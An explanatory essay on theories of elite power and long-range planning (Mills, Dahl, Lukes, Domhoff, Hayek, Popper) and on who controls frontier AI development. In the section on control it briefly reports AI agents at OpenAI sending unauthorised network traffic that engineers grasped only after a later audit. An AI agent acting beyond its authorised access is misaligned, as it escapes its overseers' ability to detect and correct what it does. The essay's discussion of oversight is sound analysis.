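# Do elites plan decades ahead, and who controls the direction of AI?

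## What is meant by planning, foresight and control

Elites are people whose positions in business, government, the military or science let them make decisions with large consequences for others. This sense of the word owes much to *The Power Elite* (1956), by the sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills added that their failure to make a decision often matters more than the decisions they do make, in a passage that the political theorist Steven Lukes quotes at length in *Power* (2005). Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its direction, or trajectory, covers what companies build, how fast, with what safeguards, and who may use the result.

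The two questions belong together because neither answer is much use alone. If a few people steer AI, it matters a great deal whether they can foresee where they are taking it, but foresight matters little if the people who have it can't steer anything. Beliefs about one question also affect beliefs about the other. A person who already thinks that a far-sighted elite runs society will tend to see the rise of AI as part of its plan, and a person who thinks nobody runs anything will see the same events as unplanned.

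### Wanting, planning, foreseeing and causing

Suppose a supermarket chain opens a large store on the edge of a small town. Ten years later, half the shops on the high street have closed, and pensioners without cars take a bus to buy bread. People in the town say the chain planned it. This explanation combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The directors of the chain may have wanted the small shops gone, but wanting something takes little effort and leaves little evidence, and the directors of every rival chain wanted the same thing.

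Planning means setting a goal and committing resources to it, not only wanting it. The planning horizon is how far ahead someone does this. If a retail chain bought a field six years before it applied for permission to build, the land registry will show when it bought the land. But the chain's papers may prove only that it planned a store, a car park and a level of sales, and they need not mention the high street.

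An unintended consequence is a result that the person acting did not aim at, even if they expected it. If a consultant told the directors that a third of the small shops would close, and the directors did not care and went ahead, they would have foreseen the closures without intending them. This counts as foresight only if somebody recorded the forecast before the event and it turned out substantially right, so a director's later claim that he always knew is not evidence.

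Causing is separate again. Online shopping might have emptied the high street anyway, with or without a store on the edge of town.

Nearly any combination of the four claims can be true while the rest are false. The usual mistake about elites is to conclude that because they gained from something, they must have wanted it, and therefore must have arranged it. The opposite mistake is just as common and suits the powerful better. People conclude that nobody is answerable for a harm because nobody intended it, which excuses the directors who read the consultant's memo.

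### Three accounts of power

Saying that an elite caused something means saying that it had power over the outcome, and political scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about how to show that. Mills described a national elite that commanded the corporations, the state and the armed forces. Floyd Hunter, in *Community Power Structure* (1953), described a small group that settled the important matters in an American city of half a million people. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that such claims can be framed so that nothing could refute them. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, a believer can posit hidden leaders behind them, and then another group behind those if they don't rule either.

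Dahl's remedy was a test with three conditions, which Lukes reproduces. The claim that a ruling elite exists is open to strict testing only if:

1. the supposed elite is a well-defined group;
2. there is a fair sample of key political decisions in which the elite wanted something different from any other likely group;
3. in those cases the elite regularly got its way.

The group must be well defined, meaning that its members can be listed by name, so that nobody can explain away contrary evidence by pointing to hidden leaders. Requiring disagreement excludes cases in which the elite merely wanted what everyone wanted, and the word "regularly" excludes a single spectacular win. In the supermarket town, a researcher would collect a series of council votes on which the chain and the townspeople disagreed, such as those on the building permit, the bus route and the parking charges, and count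 how often each side won. Dahl did roughly this in New Haven and found that different groups won on different issues.

Dahl's account defines power as winning open disputes, and its great merit is that evidence can disprove a claim about who holds power. G. William Domhoff, who studies the American upper class at the University of California at Santa Cruz, objects that Dahl turned a dispute about substance into one about method. The objection has some force, because Dahl's rules determine in advance which kinds of power a researcher can find.

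Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made that complaint precise in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that a group also has power when it keeps a matter from coming to a vote. Suppose the town council never discusses a limit on out-of-town shops, because every councillor expects the retail chain to respond by moving its jobs elsewhere. No dispute takes place, so there is no winner or loser for Dahl to count. Bachrach and Baratz later called this a nondecision, meaning a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's interests, if possible before anyone has voiced it.

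An infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, asked how a researcher was supposed to pick out the ones that matter. Bachrach and Baratz answered that there must be a grievance, open or muffled, that an observer can find. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the two men mixed up covert control by particular people with the general bias of a political system, and that their scheme does little to help empirical research.

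The best evidence on their side comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution, which Lukes describes. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally bad pollution. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several steel firms. Crenson found that for years US Steel hardly needed to do anything to suppress the issue, because its reputation was enough. Its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position. Two cities are limited evidence, and these two also differed in that Gary had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not. But Crenson also drew on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that pollution tended to fade as an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

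Lukes thought even this account was incomplete. In his original 1974 essay, he argued that the most effective power prevents people from having a grievance at all, by shaping what they want. After twenty years of advertisements and loyalty cards, the townspeople may see a weekly drive to the store as simply how people shop, and so have no complaint for an observer to find. Lukes would still ask whether they would have chosen this arrangement without the chain's influence. He defines their real interests as what they would choose without that influence.

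This account is the easiest to assert and the hardest to test. Polsby had already warned that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can dismiss anyone who disagrees as deluded. Raymond Wolfinger, another of Dahl's allies, pointed out that when people don't behave as the theory of their interests predicts, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the method offers no way to tell which. Lukes replies that a thing may exist even where it is hard to demonstrate, which is true but gives researchers little help. More usefully, he concedes that whoever makes such a claim must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must name the mechanism that prevented it.

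Lukes also drops the assumption that people exercise power consciously. US Steel, for example, may have had no policy of suppressing talk about smoke. Proving that an elite has power, on any of these accounts, therefore does not prove that it has a plan.

### How a frontier model comes to exist

A frontier model is a very large program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only a little from rules that programmers write. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, general-purpose processors became impractical for making such models, and developers turned to chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia and AMD design these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC depends on, and SK Hynix and Samsung in Korea supply memory. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and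 Oracle run these chips in data centres, and the industry calls chips and data centres together "compute". According to *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), a briefing from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, the largest training runs require enormous spending on chips, energy, cloud capacity and engineers. Researchers choose a design, assemble the data, train the model, train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, test it, and release it as an app, as a paid service for other firms, or as files that anyone may download. In autumn 2026 the best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Microsoft also builds models; Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, found that the American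 and Chinese giants work in most or all layers of this chain, from chips to apps. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, lead in models but have only a limited presence in the markets for chips and cloud services, and they secure much of their compute through partnerships and investment deals.

### Control

Someone can have power over part of this chain without controlling where it leads. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the working capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that capacity when they should. A shorter version of the definition adds that they can reverse the action and have something to lose if they don't act. Where a step is irreversible,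 control exists only beforehand. For example, a council that orders a study of the high street after the last butcher has retired still has authority over the street, but it is too late to control that outcome.

Control of AI can be technical or institutional. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or switch off the machine. Institutional control means that somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to switch it off. Institutional control depends on technical control, since an order to stop the machine is useless if the machine cannot be stopped. But a working switch is not enough if nobody who can reach it has the authority to use it, or if they learn of the problem too late. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in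 July.

Rosenbacke and colleagues turn the definition into questions for any laboratory, investor, ministry or hospital. Who inside the organisation can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the result? They accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and either a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation or an admission that it has done neither. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the remedy. The definition holds without the remedy, though. It implies that a company founder may win every open dispute, keep awkward subjects off the agenda and shape what millions of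 people want from a computer, and still lack control, because he can start things that he cannot stop in time.

### The counterfactual test

All of these concepts raise the question of what would otherwise have happened. Lukes observes that saying one party exercised power over another always implies that, without it, the other would have thought or acted differently. The counterfactual test, which makes this implication explicit, is to ask what would have changed if a given actor had chosen differently or had never existed.

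The hard case is when several causes are each sufficient. Suppose two supermarket chains want to build at the edge of a town, and the council will allow only one store. The first chain builds, but the second would have built if the first had stayed away. Both had the power to bring a large store to the town, but neither made a difference to whether one came. Lukes distinguishes having such power from making a difference, and adds that making a difference doesn't guarantee getting one's way. For example, the store might harm the town so much that families move out and sales fall. The chain would then have changed the town a good deal without getting what it wanted.

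The result of the test depends largely on which outcome it is applied to. The first chain may have decided whether the store had a bus stop without affecting whether the town got a store. Similarly, a single laboratory might have little effect on whether anyone builds a certain kind of AI, somewhat more on the year it arrives, and a great deal on the safeguards it has on release. Arguments that the head of the laboratory "controls AI", or has no real influence, usually go wrong by treating one of these outcomes as all of them.

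Nobody can rerun history, so applying the test means estimating what would have happened otherwise. Crenson used East Chicago to estimate what Gary would have done without US Steel. AI has no comparable second case, and the nearest substitute is to look at what everyone else did after a company paused, a government intervened or a supplier refused to sell. The test also settles less about blame than people tend to hope. The first chain cannot excuse building a store it knew would do harm by pointing out that its rival would have built one too. Several heads of AI laboratories made a similar argument in September 2026, when they said that development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. They may well be right about what their competitors would do, but that leaves open what each of them could have done differently inside his own company.

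## The case that elites plan over decades

Gaetano Mosca, a Sicilian jurist, argued in the 1890s that a hundred people who act together will beat a thousand who do not, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time. He concluded that a minority rules every society, whatever its form of government. The economist Vilfredo Pareto agreed that a few always rule, but thought that no few rule for long. In his view, an elite that stops admitting able people from below weakens, and a more ambitious one replaces it. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied the German Social Democrats, a hard case for such a theory because they wanted to end the rule of the few. He found that salaried officials knew the files, edited the newspapers and prepared the congresses, and that the members, who had other jobs, mostly let them run the party.

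These writers explain how a small organised group can outlast and outmanoeuvre a large public, which it must do to carry out any long plan. They don't show that the group looks far ahead. In Michels's account, officials mainly want to keep their posts, and in Pareto's, elites don't foresee their own replacement.

### Mills and the top posts

In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) held that the men who commanded America's corporations, government and armed forces got their power from their posts. Without their posts, money and staff, he argued, the hundred most powerful men in the country would be powerless. These men had similar origins and educations, and moved easily between business, government and the military. Their organisations also shared interests, such as a permanent, privately owned war industry. They sometimes coordinated explicitly, especially in wartime.

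Mills also argued that elites matter when a few people make decisions with enormous effects. Observers can often trace the resulting events to an identifiable group, and his examples included the atomic bombing of Japan and the decision to fight in Korea. He contrasted these with outcomes that people call fate, which nobody intended and which result from countless people each making small decisions.

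C. Wright Mills did not believe that elites followed a master plan, though he is easily mistaken for someone who did. He called the idea of an all-powerful elite a secular substitute for the will of God. He denied that the power elite had arisen from a plan, or that its coordination was total, continuous or even "very surefooted". Its members, he wrote, often miscalculated and brought about consequences they had not intended.

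Mills's argument is therefore about who decides at critical moments, and most of his examples lasted days or months. Planning over decades needs people who have time to think that far ahead while officials handle immediate problems. Domhoff criticised Mills for leaving out the organisations that employ such people, and made those organisations central to his own theory.

### From money to policy

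Domhoff's theory describes a "policy-planning network" that starts with corporate wealth. Owners and executives of the largest companies finance foundations and sit on their boards. The foundations pay for think tanks and university institutes, where experts turn a general worry (say, that other countries will shut out American exports) into reports and proposals. The experts take these to policy-discussion groups, where executives, lawyers, academics and officials meet. According to Domhoff's *Why and How the Corporate Rich and the CFR Reshaped the Global Economy*, executives learn the issues there, moderate conservatives and ultraconservatives bargain over their differences, and everyone sees who might be good at a government job. The proposals then reach the White House, congressional committees and the serious newspapers, and some of the people who drafted them take government posts.

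The network, as Domhoff describes it, works on matters that concern business as a whole, whereas a trade association lobbies for things like a tax break for its members. The broader matters take longer to settle, so the network has more reason to look ahead.

Tom Mills and Domhoff (2023) tested whether the ties exist and last by tracing connections between the directors of six long-established foundations, think tanks and discussion groups and the 250 largest American corporations in 1935–36 and 2010–11. The six were well connected in both periods, and did more to link the corporations to each other in the second. A structure that lasts 75 years could carry a plan for that long, but shared directors are not evidence of what the organizations discussed. The sociologist Mintz points out that Domhoff's early evidence rested on a socially close-knit upper class, and that the world is quite different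 in the age of Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

Conspiracy theorists write about the same organisations, and Domhoff has argued with them since 1970. They describe a secret worldwide elite that has sought to rule since the late eighteenth century and is always about to succeed. In his view, they exaggerate the power of the corporate rich, misread their motives and miss the disputes between the internationally minded members and the rest. His online essay *The Class-Domination Theory of Power* notes that the leaders of the network sometimes fight among themselves. His best counterexample is the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York discussion group that conspiracy theorists often portray as the elite's headquarters. Internationally minded businessmen and scholars founded it in 1921 because they were losing the argument over foreign policy, and it had little or no influence until the late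 1930s. It also publishes annual reports and a well-known journal.

### The War and Peace Studies, 1939–45

The Council succeeded the Inquiry, a group of academics who had prepared President Woodrow Wilson for the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 (Grose, 2006, *Continuing the Inquiry*). When war broke out again, the Council's leaders wanted to prepare earlier. On 12 September 1939, less than two weeks after Germany invaded Poland, two of them visited the State Department and offered to study what the United States should want from the eventual peace.

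The State Department needed the help. According to Barnes (2015), in *Think Tanks and a New Order in East Asia*, its Far East division had eleven officers in 1939, and in 1937 the head of the division had complained that daily business made careful long-range study almost impossible. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Council's work, starting with $44,500 in December 1939. About a hundred bankers, lawyers, economists, editors and officers took part. The project held 362 meetings and sent the State Department 682 documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (1946).

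The economists, led by Alvin Hansen of Harvard and Jacob Viner of the University of Chicago, had the most far-reaching ideas. In the summer of 1940, with France defeated, they asked how much of the world the American economy needed in order to prosper without heavy government control. They divided the world into blocs and worked out what each produced, bought and sold. The Western Hemisphere alone was not enough. It produced more food than it could consume, and the United States would have lost almost two thirds of its foreign trade by retreating into it. The economists found that the country would also need the Pacific, the Far East and the British Empire. By the end of the year, the Council's planners were calling the combined territory the "Grand Area". In a memorandum of 19 October 1940, nearly fourteen months before the United States entered the war, they wrote that it "proposes to hold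 unquestioned power" and must therefore rearm completely.

Much of what the planners wanted came about. The State Department hired the Council's research secretaries and put several leading Council members on its own planning committee. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and by the 1950s American alliances covered much of the Grand Area. Domhoff goes further and traces thirty years of war in Vietnam to the planners' belief that Britain and Japan needed South-East Asia's markets and raw materials. He grants that American leaders could have chosen differently at many points.

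It is less clear how much of this happened because of the Council. The historian Robert Schulzinger, whose 1984 history of the Council Domhoff disputes, concluded that decision-makers usually ignored the studies. Santoro, who analysed the memoranda, found that postwar strategy came from many sources, with the Council assisting. John Maynard Keynes in London and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury drafted the rival plans that became the IMF. Domhoff himself describes how New York bankers and ultraconservative businessmen watered down the plans for the fund, and how nationalists in business blocked a planned International Trade Organization in Congress. In 1945, the United States produced about half of the world's industrial output. It would have dominated the postwar economy even without the Council's 682 memoranda, though perhaps through different institutions.

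The planners also had to keep revising their forecasts. The historian Stephen Wertheim argues in *Tomorrow, the World* that the small circle that made American foreign policy still wanted British pre-eminence to continue as late as 1940, and gave up the idea only after the Axis conquests. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls in its own report that its groups first pictured Germany as a besieged fortress, then had to prepare for the possible defeat of Britain, and then for a war that included America. In December 1940, most participants thought they had to plan for German control of Western Europe for the immediate future.

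Expertise did not always help. Owen Lattimore, the Council's leading authority on China, told a planning meeting in 1942 that he could judge Chinese politics from Washington by reading Chinese newspapers. Barnes notes that these papers printed only what the government approved. Lattimore hoped to build American support for Chiang Kai-shek, whose government lost the mainland in 1949.

Still, the choice of a larger American role was deliberate. President Gerald Ford later attributed it to "circumstances, destiny, fate, or whatever you call it". LSE's *Book Review* (2021) contrasts his remark with Wertheim's evidence that foreign policy elites consciously rethought their country's place in the world. The planners kept the aim of a large, open trading area under American leadership even as nearly every related forecast became outdated.

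### The Mont Pelerin Society

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek planned further ahead than anyone at the Council, and had far less access to power. In April 1947, he gathered about forty scholars and journalists at a hotel on Mont Pèlerin, above Lake Geneva. They included Milton Friedman and the philosopher Karl Popper, who soon became the best-known critic of the belief that social events happen because someone planned them. Swiss businessmen and an American foundation, the Volker Fund, covered much of the cost.

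The new society said it would spread no propaganda and align with no party, and that its members would exchange ideas on how to preserve a free society. Hayek set out the strategy in his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism*. He argued that socialists had first won over teachers, journalists and writers, and that politicians had followed a generation or more later. Believers in free markets, he wrote, should do the same and expect to wait as long.

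Antony Fisher, an English farmer who had read Hayek, wanted to go into politics. Hayek advised him to influence opinion instead, and in 1955 Fisher helped found the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, funding it largely with profits from intensive chicken farming. Other think tanks followed, including the Heritage Foundation in Washington in 1973 and the Centre for Policy Studies in London in 1974. Margaret Thatcher, who had helped found the Centre, became prime minister in 1979, 32 years after the meeting at the hotel. Her government sold state companies, cut the top rates of income tax and weakened the unions.

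Friedman explained the timing well in 1982, when he wrote that only a crisis brings real change and that what people then do depends on the ideas lying around. The society had no part in causing the oil shock of 1973 or the British inflation that passed 20 per cent in 1975. Its opponents moved in the same direction. James Callaghan's Labour government accepted spending cuts in return for an IMF loan in 1976, Jimmy Carter deregulated American airlines in 1978, and from 1984 a Labour government in New Zealand carried out one of the most radical market programmes anywhere. Some turn away from postwar economic policy would probably have come without Hayek. The society and the think tanks had more effect on the form it took, because they had spent decades working out proposals that a government could adopt.

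The result was also not quite what the founders intended. The historian Angus Burgin shows in *The Great Persuasion* (2012) that many of them distrusted unrestrained markets and wanted something more moderate than Friedman later popularised. Friedman's admirers were disappointed too, because the British state was still spending well over a third of national income when Thatcher left office in 1990.

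### The conservative legal movement

The political scientist Steven Teles had access to the private files of several conservative organisations for *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), so his account includes the planners' failures. By the 1970s, liberals dominated American law schools and public-interest law groups. Republicans could win elections and still lose in court. In 1971, Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who joined the Supreme Court a few months later, wrote a memorandum urging the US Chamber of Commerce to organise a defence of business, including in the courts. People who see a master plan often start with this memorandum.

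Teles found that the first attempts, by the conservative law firms of the 1970s, changed little. The firms depended on local businesses and tended to defend those businesses' particular interests. Around 1980, a scathing report by the lawyer Michael Horowitz helped persuade donors to try something slower. The Olin Foundation, whose money came from chemicals and munitions, paid for leading law schools to run programmes in law and economics, a method of judging legal rules by their economic effects. In 1982, students at Yale and Chicago founded the Federalist Society, which held debates and left lawsuits to others. Its planning horizon was about the length of a legal career, since a student who joined that year might be ready for a senior judgeship around 2005.

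By the end of 2020, Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine justices of the Supreme Court, most of them with ties to the Federalist Society. The court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. In 2024, it overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Conservative lawyers had tended to like the doctrine in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's appointees ran the agencies, and Antonin Scalia, an early supporter of the society, was its best-known defender. The 2024 ruling was therefore not the end of a forty-year campaign, though many conservatives celebrated it as one.

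Luck also explains much of the movement's success. Scalia died in February 2016, and the Republican Senate refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee. Donald Trump then narrowly won the presidency, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg died weeks before the 2020 election. The movement could have candidates ready for a vacancy, but it couldn't control when one occurred. Religious voters had also been demanding judges opposed to abortion for decades, regardless of Olin's grants. Teles himself rejects the idea of a flawless master plan. He describes patrons who backed several projects, waited, and kept paying for the ones that worked.

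### How often do the rich get their way?

The War and Peace Studies, the Mont Pelerin Society and the Federalist Society are famous because much of what they wanted happened. A list of successes can't show how often elites succeed, so some political scientists have studied large numbers of decisions.

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with a middle income and people at the 90th percentile, who earned more than nine tenths of the population. They also recorded the positions of the main interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years. They then estimated the effect of each group's preferences while holding the others constant.

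The wishes of average citizens seemed to affect policy when Gilens and Page considered them alone, but that effect fell almost to zero once they included the wishes of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four fifths did.

Critics reanalysed the same data. Average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence, and Bashir (2015) argued that the method tends to understate the influence of average citizens. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way roughly as often as the affluent. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) counted only 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups took opposite sides, of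 which the affluent won 53 per cent and average citizens 47 per cent. Gilens and Page had anticipated part of the objection, arguing that average citizens who get what they want only because richer people want it too are lucky and have no influence of their own.

Both sides have a point, but the critics' count makes it hard to say that the affluent simply rule. The study is also an indirect test of elite planning, because people at the 90th percentile of income are more often dentists than heads of foundations, and it tracks outcomes over four years rather than decades. The most useful result for the planning question may be that only 45 per cent of proposed changes were adopted even when the affluent overwhelmingly supported them. This suggests that wealthy Americans are better able to block changes than to steer policy.

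### Does China follow a hundred-year strategy?

The Chinese Communist Party plans openly. It has issued five-year plans since 1953, its 2017 plan for artificial intelligence runs to 2030, and its leaders have promised "national rejuvenation" by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. People disagree about whether its leaders also follow a long-term strategy to displace the United States.

Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that Chinese hardliners have worked since 1949 to overtake America within a century while hiding their purpose. His evidence includes the testimony of defectors, military writings and lessons that Chinese strategists draw from ancient wars. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on Chinese foreign policy, examined the book in *Shaky Foundations* (2019) and concluded that Pillsbury's sources do not support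 the claim of a hundred-year plan.

Rush Doshi makes a more careful case in *The Long Game* (2021), comparing Party documents, leaders' speeches and memoirs with what China did. In his account, the leadership set out after 1989 to blunt American power quietly, turned after 2008 to building its own power in Asia, and from about 2016 extended the effort to the world. He tests this partly against the navy's choice of weapons. In the first period, the navy concentrated on submarines, mines and missiles, which could keep American ships away. It shifted its focus to aircraft carriers, which can project power abroad, only later.

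Johnston doubts that there is one American-led order for China to overthrow. He argues that there are several, in areas such as trade, arms control and human rights, and that Beijing supports some and resists others. In *What Does China Want?*, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan (2025) studied official speeches and articles and found that China's aims were limited and fairly stable, mostly concerning its own borders, sovereignty and economic relations.

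Doshi's version is much stronger than the other because he dates his claims and checks what Beijing said against what it did. But China's growing economy would have paid for a larger navy whether or not anyone meant to displace America, so the naval buildup is consistent with either explanation. Doshi also ties each change of strategy to shocks that Beijing had not planned: first the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, then the 2008 financial crisis, then the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Even in his account, China's leaders kept the same goal but decided when to act as events unfolded.

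### One plan or many

The documents establish that elites make plans lasting ten, twenty or forty years, and that some of those plans make a difference. The claim that one coordinated plan lies behind them needs different evidence, and the American and British cases count against it. Hansen, who helped lead the Council's economists, was the most prominent American Keynesian, and Hayek's circle spent much of its energy fighting Keynesian ideas. Friedman was attacking the IMF's system of fixed exchange rates by 1953, less than ten years after Bretton Woods. One group of planners thus spent decades trying to undo the work of another. A believer can always place a hidden group behind both, which is the regress Dahl complained of. To make the claim testable, the believer would need records, made before the events, showing that a common centre sent instructions or money to people who were fighting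 each other in public.

Secrecy alone proves little either way. The War and Peace Studies were confidential, and their participants agreed to forgo public credit. But in 1946, the Council on Foreign Relations told its members what the groups had done and listed all but a few of their memoranda. Domhoff thinks Soviet spies in the State Department and the White House had very likely been sending copies to Moscow by then.

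## The case that no group steers society by a long plan

The planners at the Council on Foreign Relations got much of the open trading area they wanted, although most of their forecasts proved wrong. Sceptics about elite planning would attribute that success to luck. They argue that actions have unexpected results, that no planner can gather enough knowledge, that elites disagree among themselves, and that people in power rarely look more than a few years ahead. Each argument needs its own test because each rules out a different kind of plan.

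### Unintended consequences

In 1936, the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an article on why people so often fail to foresee the results of what they do. Sometimes they don't know enough, and finding out would take more time than they have. Sometimes they make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so badly that they refuse to think about the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act on a value that forbids them to weigh consequences. Merton's example was the Puritans, who worked hard and spent little because they thought God required it. The wealth they built up as a result weakened their religion.

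His last cause was that a public prediction can change what happens. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and that workers would become more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, more workers organised, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described. Planners who work in the open have the same problem, because an elite that announces a forty-year goal gives its opponents decades to prepare. Secret planners avoid this, but they are more prone to ignorance and error because they can't ask outsiders to check their assumptions.

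Merton's list covers how plans go wrong but not how often they do. Karl Popper made a stronger claim in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he attacked the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper accepted that people conspire, but thought that few conspiracies ultimately succeed. He also pointed out that many events happen without anyone intending them. A man who wants to buy a house does not want house prices to rise, but he tends to push them up by entering the market. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper thought that social science should explain exactly this sort of result.

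Popper's remarks filled only a few pages, and philosophers largely ignored them for fifty years. Charles Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited*, then argued that Popper had refuted a view that almost nobody holds. Popper defined the theory as the view that every social event results from a successful plot. But even politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must believe that plots can fail. And the fact that some events are unplanned does not show that any particular event was unplanned.

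Pigden also denied that conspirators nearly always fail. People can carry out most steps of a long plan before it collapses. Lenin never got the society he had described in *The State and Revolution*, but his party plotted to take power and succeeded. In 1688, a group of English noblemen invited William of Orange to England, he assembled an army without revealing its purpose, and James II's leading officers deserted by arrangement. Pigden argues that if failure includes long-run results the plotters would have disliked, the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute, because such results always happen eventually.

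Galbraith (2022), in *Pigden Revisited*, argues that Pigden misread Popper, who was criticising social science that looks only for people's intentions, not belief in particular conspiracies. If so, the two philosophers disagree less than it seems, and Popper gives no reason to dismiss a claim about a named group and a specific plan before looking at the evidence. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, says the dominant view among philosophers is that each such theory should be judged on its merits, though he argues for more suspicion. But the successful conspiracies Pigden cites are weak evidence that groups can plan over decades. The plot against James II took months, and its immediate aim was to remove one king.

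### Dispersed knowledge

Merton's planners might have gained the knowledge they lacked with more time, but Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody can collect much of what a central planner would need. An economy depends on facts about particular places and moments, such as an idle machine in one workshop or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these facts, often only briefly. A planning office receives statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality and so may omit the details a decision depends on.

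Hayek thought prices largely solve this problem. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and tens of thousands of users use less of it, though hardly any of them know why and nobody has ordered them to. In his view, economists were arguing about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves, not about whether to plan at all.

One case of planning from above in the political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) has an exceptionally long horizon. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began managing woods over the many decades that a conifer takes to mature. Their rulers wanted a steady income from timber, so the foresters estimated how much wood each forest held and how much they could fell each year. Because mixed woodland is hard to measure, over time they replaced much of it with straight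 rows of Norway spruce, all the same age. Peasants lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters had left out of their tables.

The first crop of spruce grew so well that other countries copied the method. The second did much worse in many places, and Scott quotes one estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The first crop had drawn on rich soil left by the old forest, and the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that would have renewed it. Storms and insects also did more damage to trees of a single species and age. Later foresters tried to replace some of what their predecessors had removed by putting up nesting boxes and raising ant colonies, which schoolchildren helped look after.

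Scott mostly chose schemes that failed, so his book can't show how often large schemes fail. The forestry scheme was also only partly a failure. The rulers wanted money from timber, and the scheme provided it for longer than any of them lived. The harm fell on peasants, who lost what the tables left out, and on later foresters, who had to deal with the damaged soil.

Hayek's argument applies most strongly to anyone who wants to direct what millions of people do every day. A narrower aim requires much less knowledge. Less than two years after publishing the article, Hayek gathered his allies at Mont Pèlerin for a campaign that he expected to last a generation. He needed to know which young scholars were promising and who might pay their train fares, but he didn't need the knowledge required to run an economy, such as who was short of tin.

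### New Haven, twice

Members of a group with a narrow aim still have to agree on it. The most famous evidence that elites are too divided to rule comes from New Haven, Connecticut, which Dahl studied for *Who Governs?* (1961). In 1957, fifty property owners, most of them companies, held nearly a third of the city's real estate by assessed value. Dahl asked whether such wealth brought control of everything else. Before 1840, he found, one small group of old families had wealth, education, high social standing and the main positions in church and government. By the 1950s, the old families still had social standing, but businessmen had the money and politicians from immigrant backgrounds had the votes. Dahl called this "dispersed inequalities".

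He then reconstructed decisions about party nominations, public schools and urban renewal. In urban renewal, the city used mostly federal money to buy and clear districts it called slums, then resold the land. Dahl found that different kinds of decisions had different leaders. The central figure in renewal was Richard Lee, who became mayor in 1954 and, in Dahl's account, had to coax and bargain to win businessmen's support. Dahl's team interviewed fifty prominent people who had taken part in the city's decisions, and none hinted at a secret ruling group. He thought such a group was unlikely to stay so well hidden, since scholars and reporters had managed to describe the supposed hidden rulers of other cities.

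In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff reached the opposite conclusion using Chamber of Commerce minutes, planning documents, club membership lists, company directorships and Dahl's own interview transcripts, which Dahl let him read. These records show that businessmen had worked on renewal plans since the early 1940s. In 1944, Douglas Orr, an architect whose clients included Yale, recommended removing the housing from the Oak Street area, a poor neighbourhood near the university and the hospital. He wanted the land for business, roads, medical offices, and homes for professionals and graduate students. The city's first renewal project carried out these recommendations about ten years later.

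A week after Lee won the election of November 1953, the Chamber's leaders decided to ask for a meeting and urge him to start. Their minutes record that he was "in entire agreement". Lee had worked for the Chamber and then for Yale. In one of Dahl's transcripts, Yale's president explains that the Oak Street project depended on the university's offer to buy land, because federal rules required a firm bid from a private institution.

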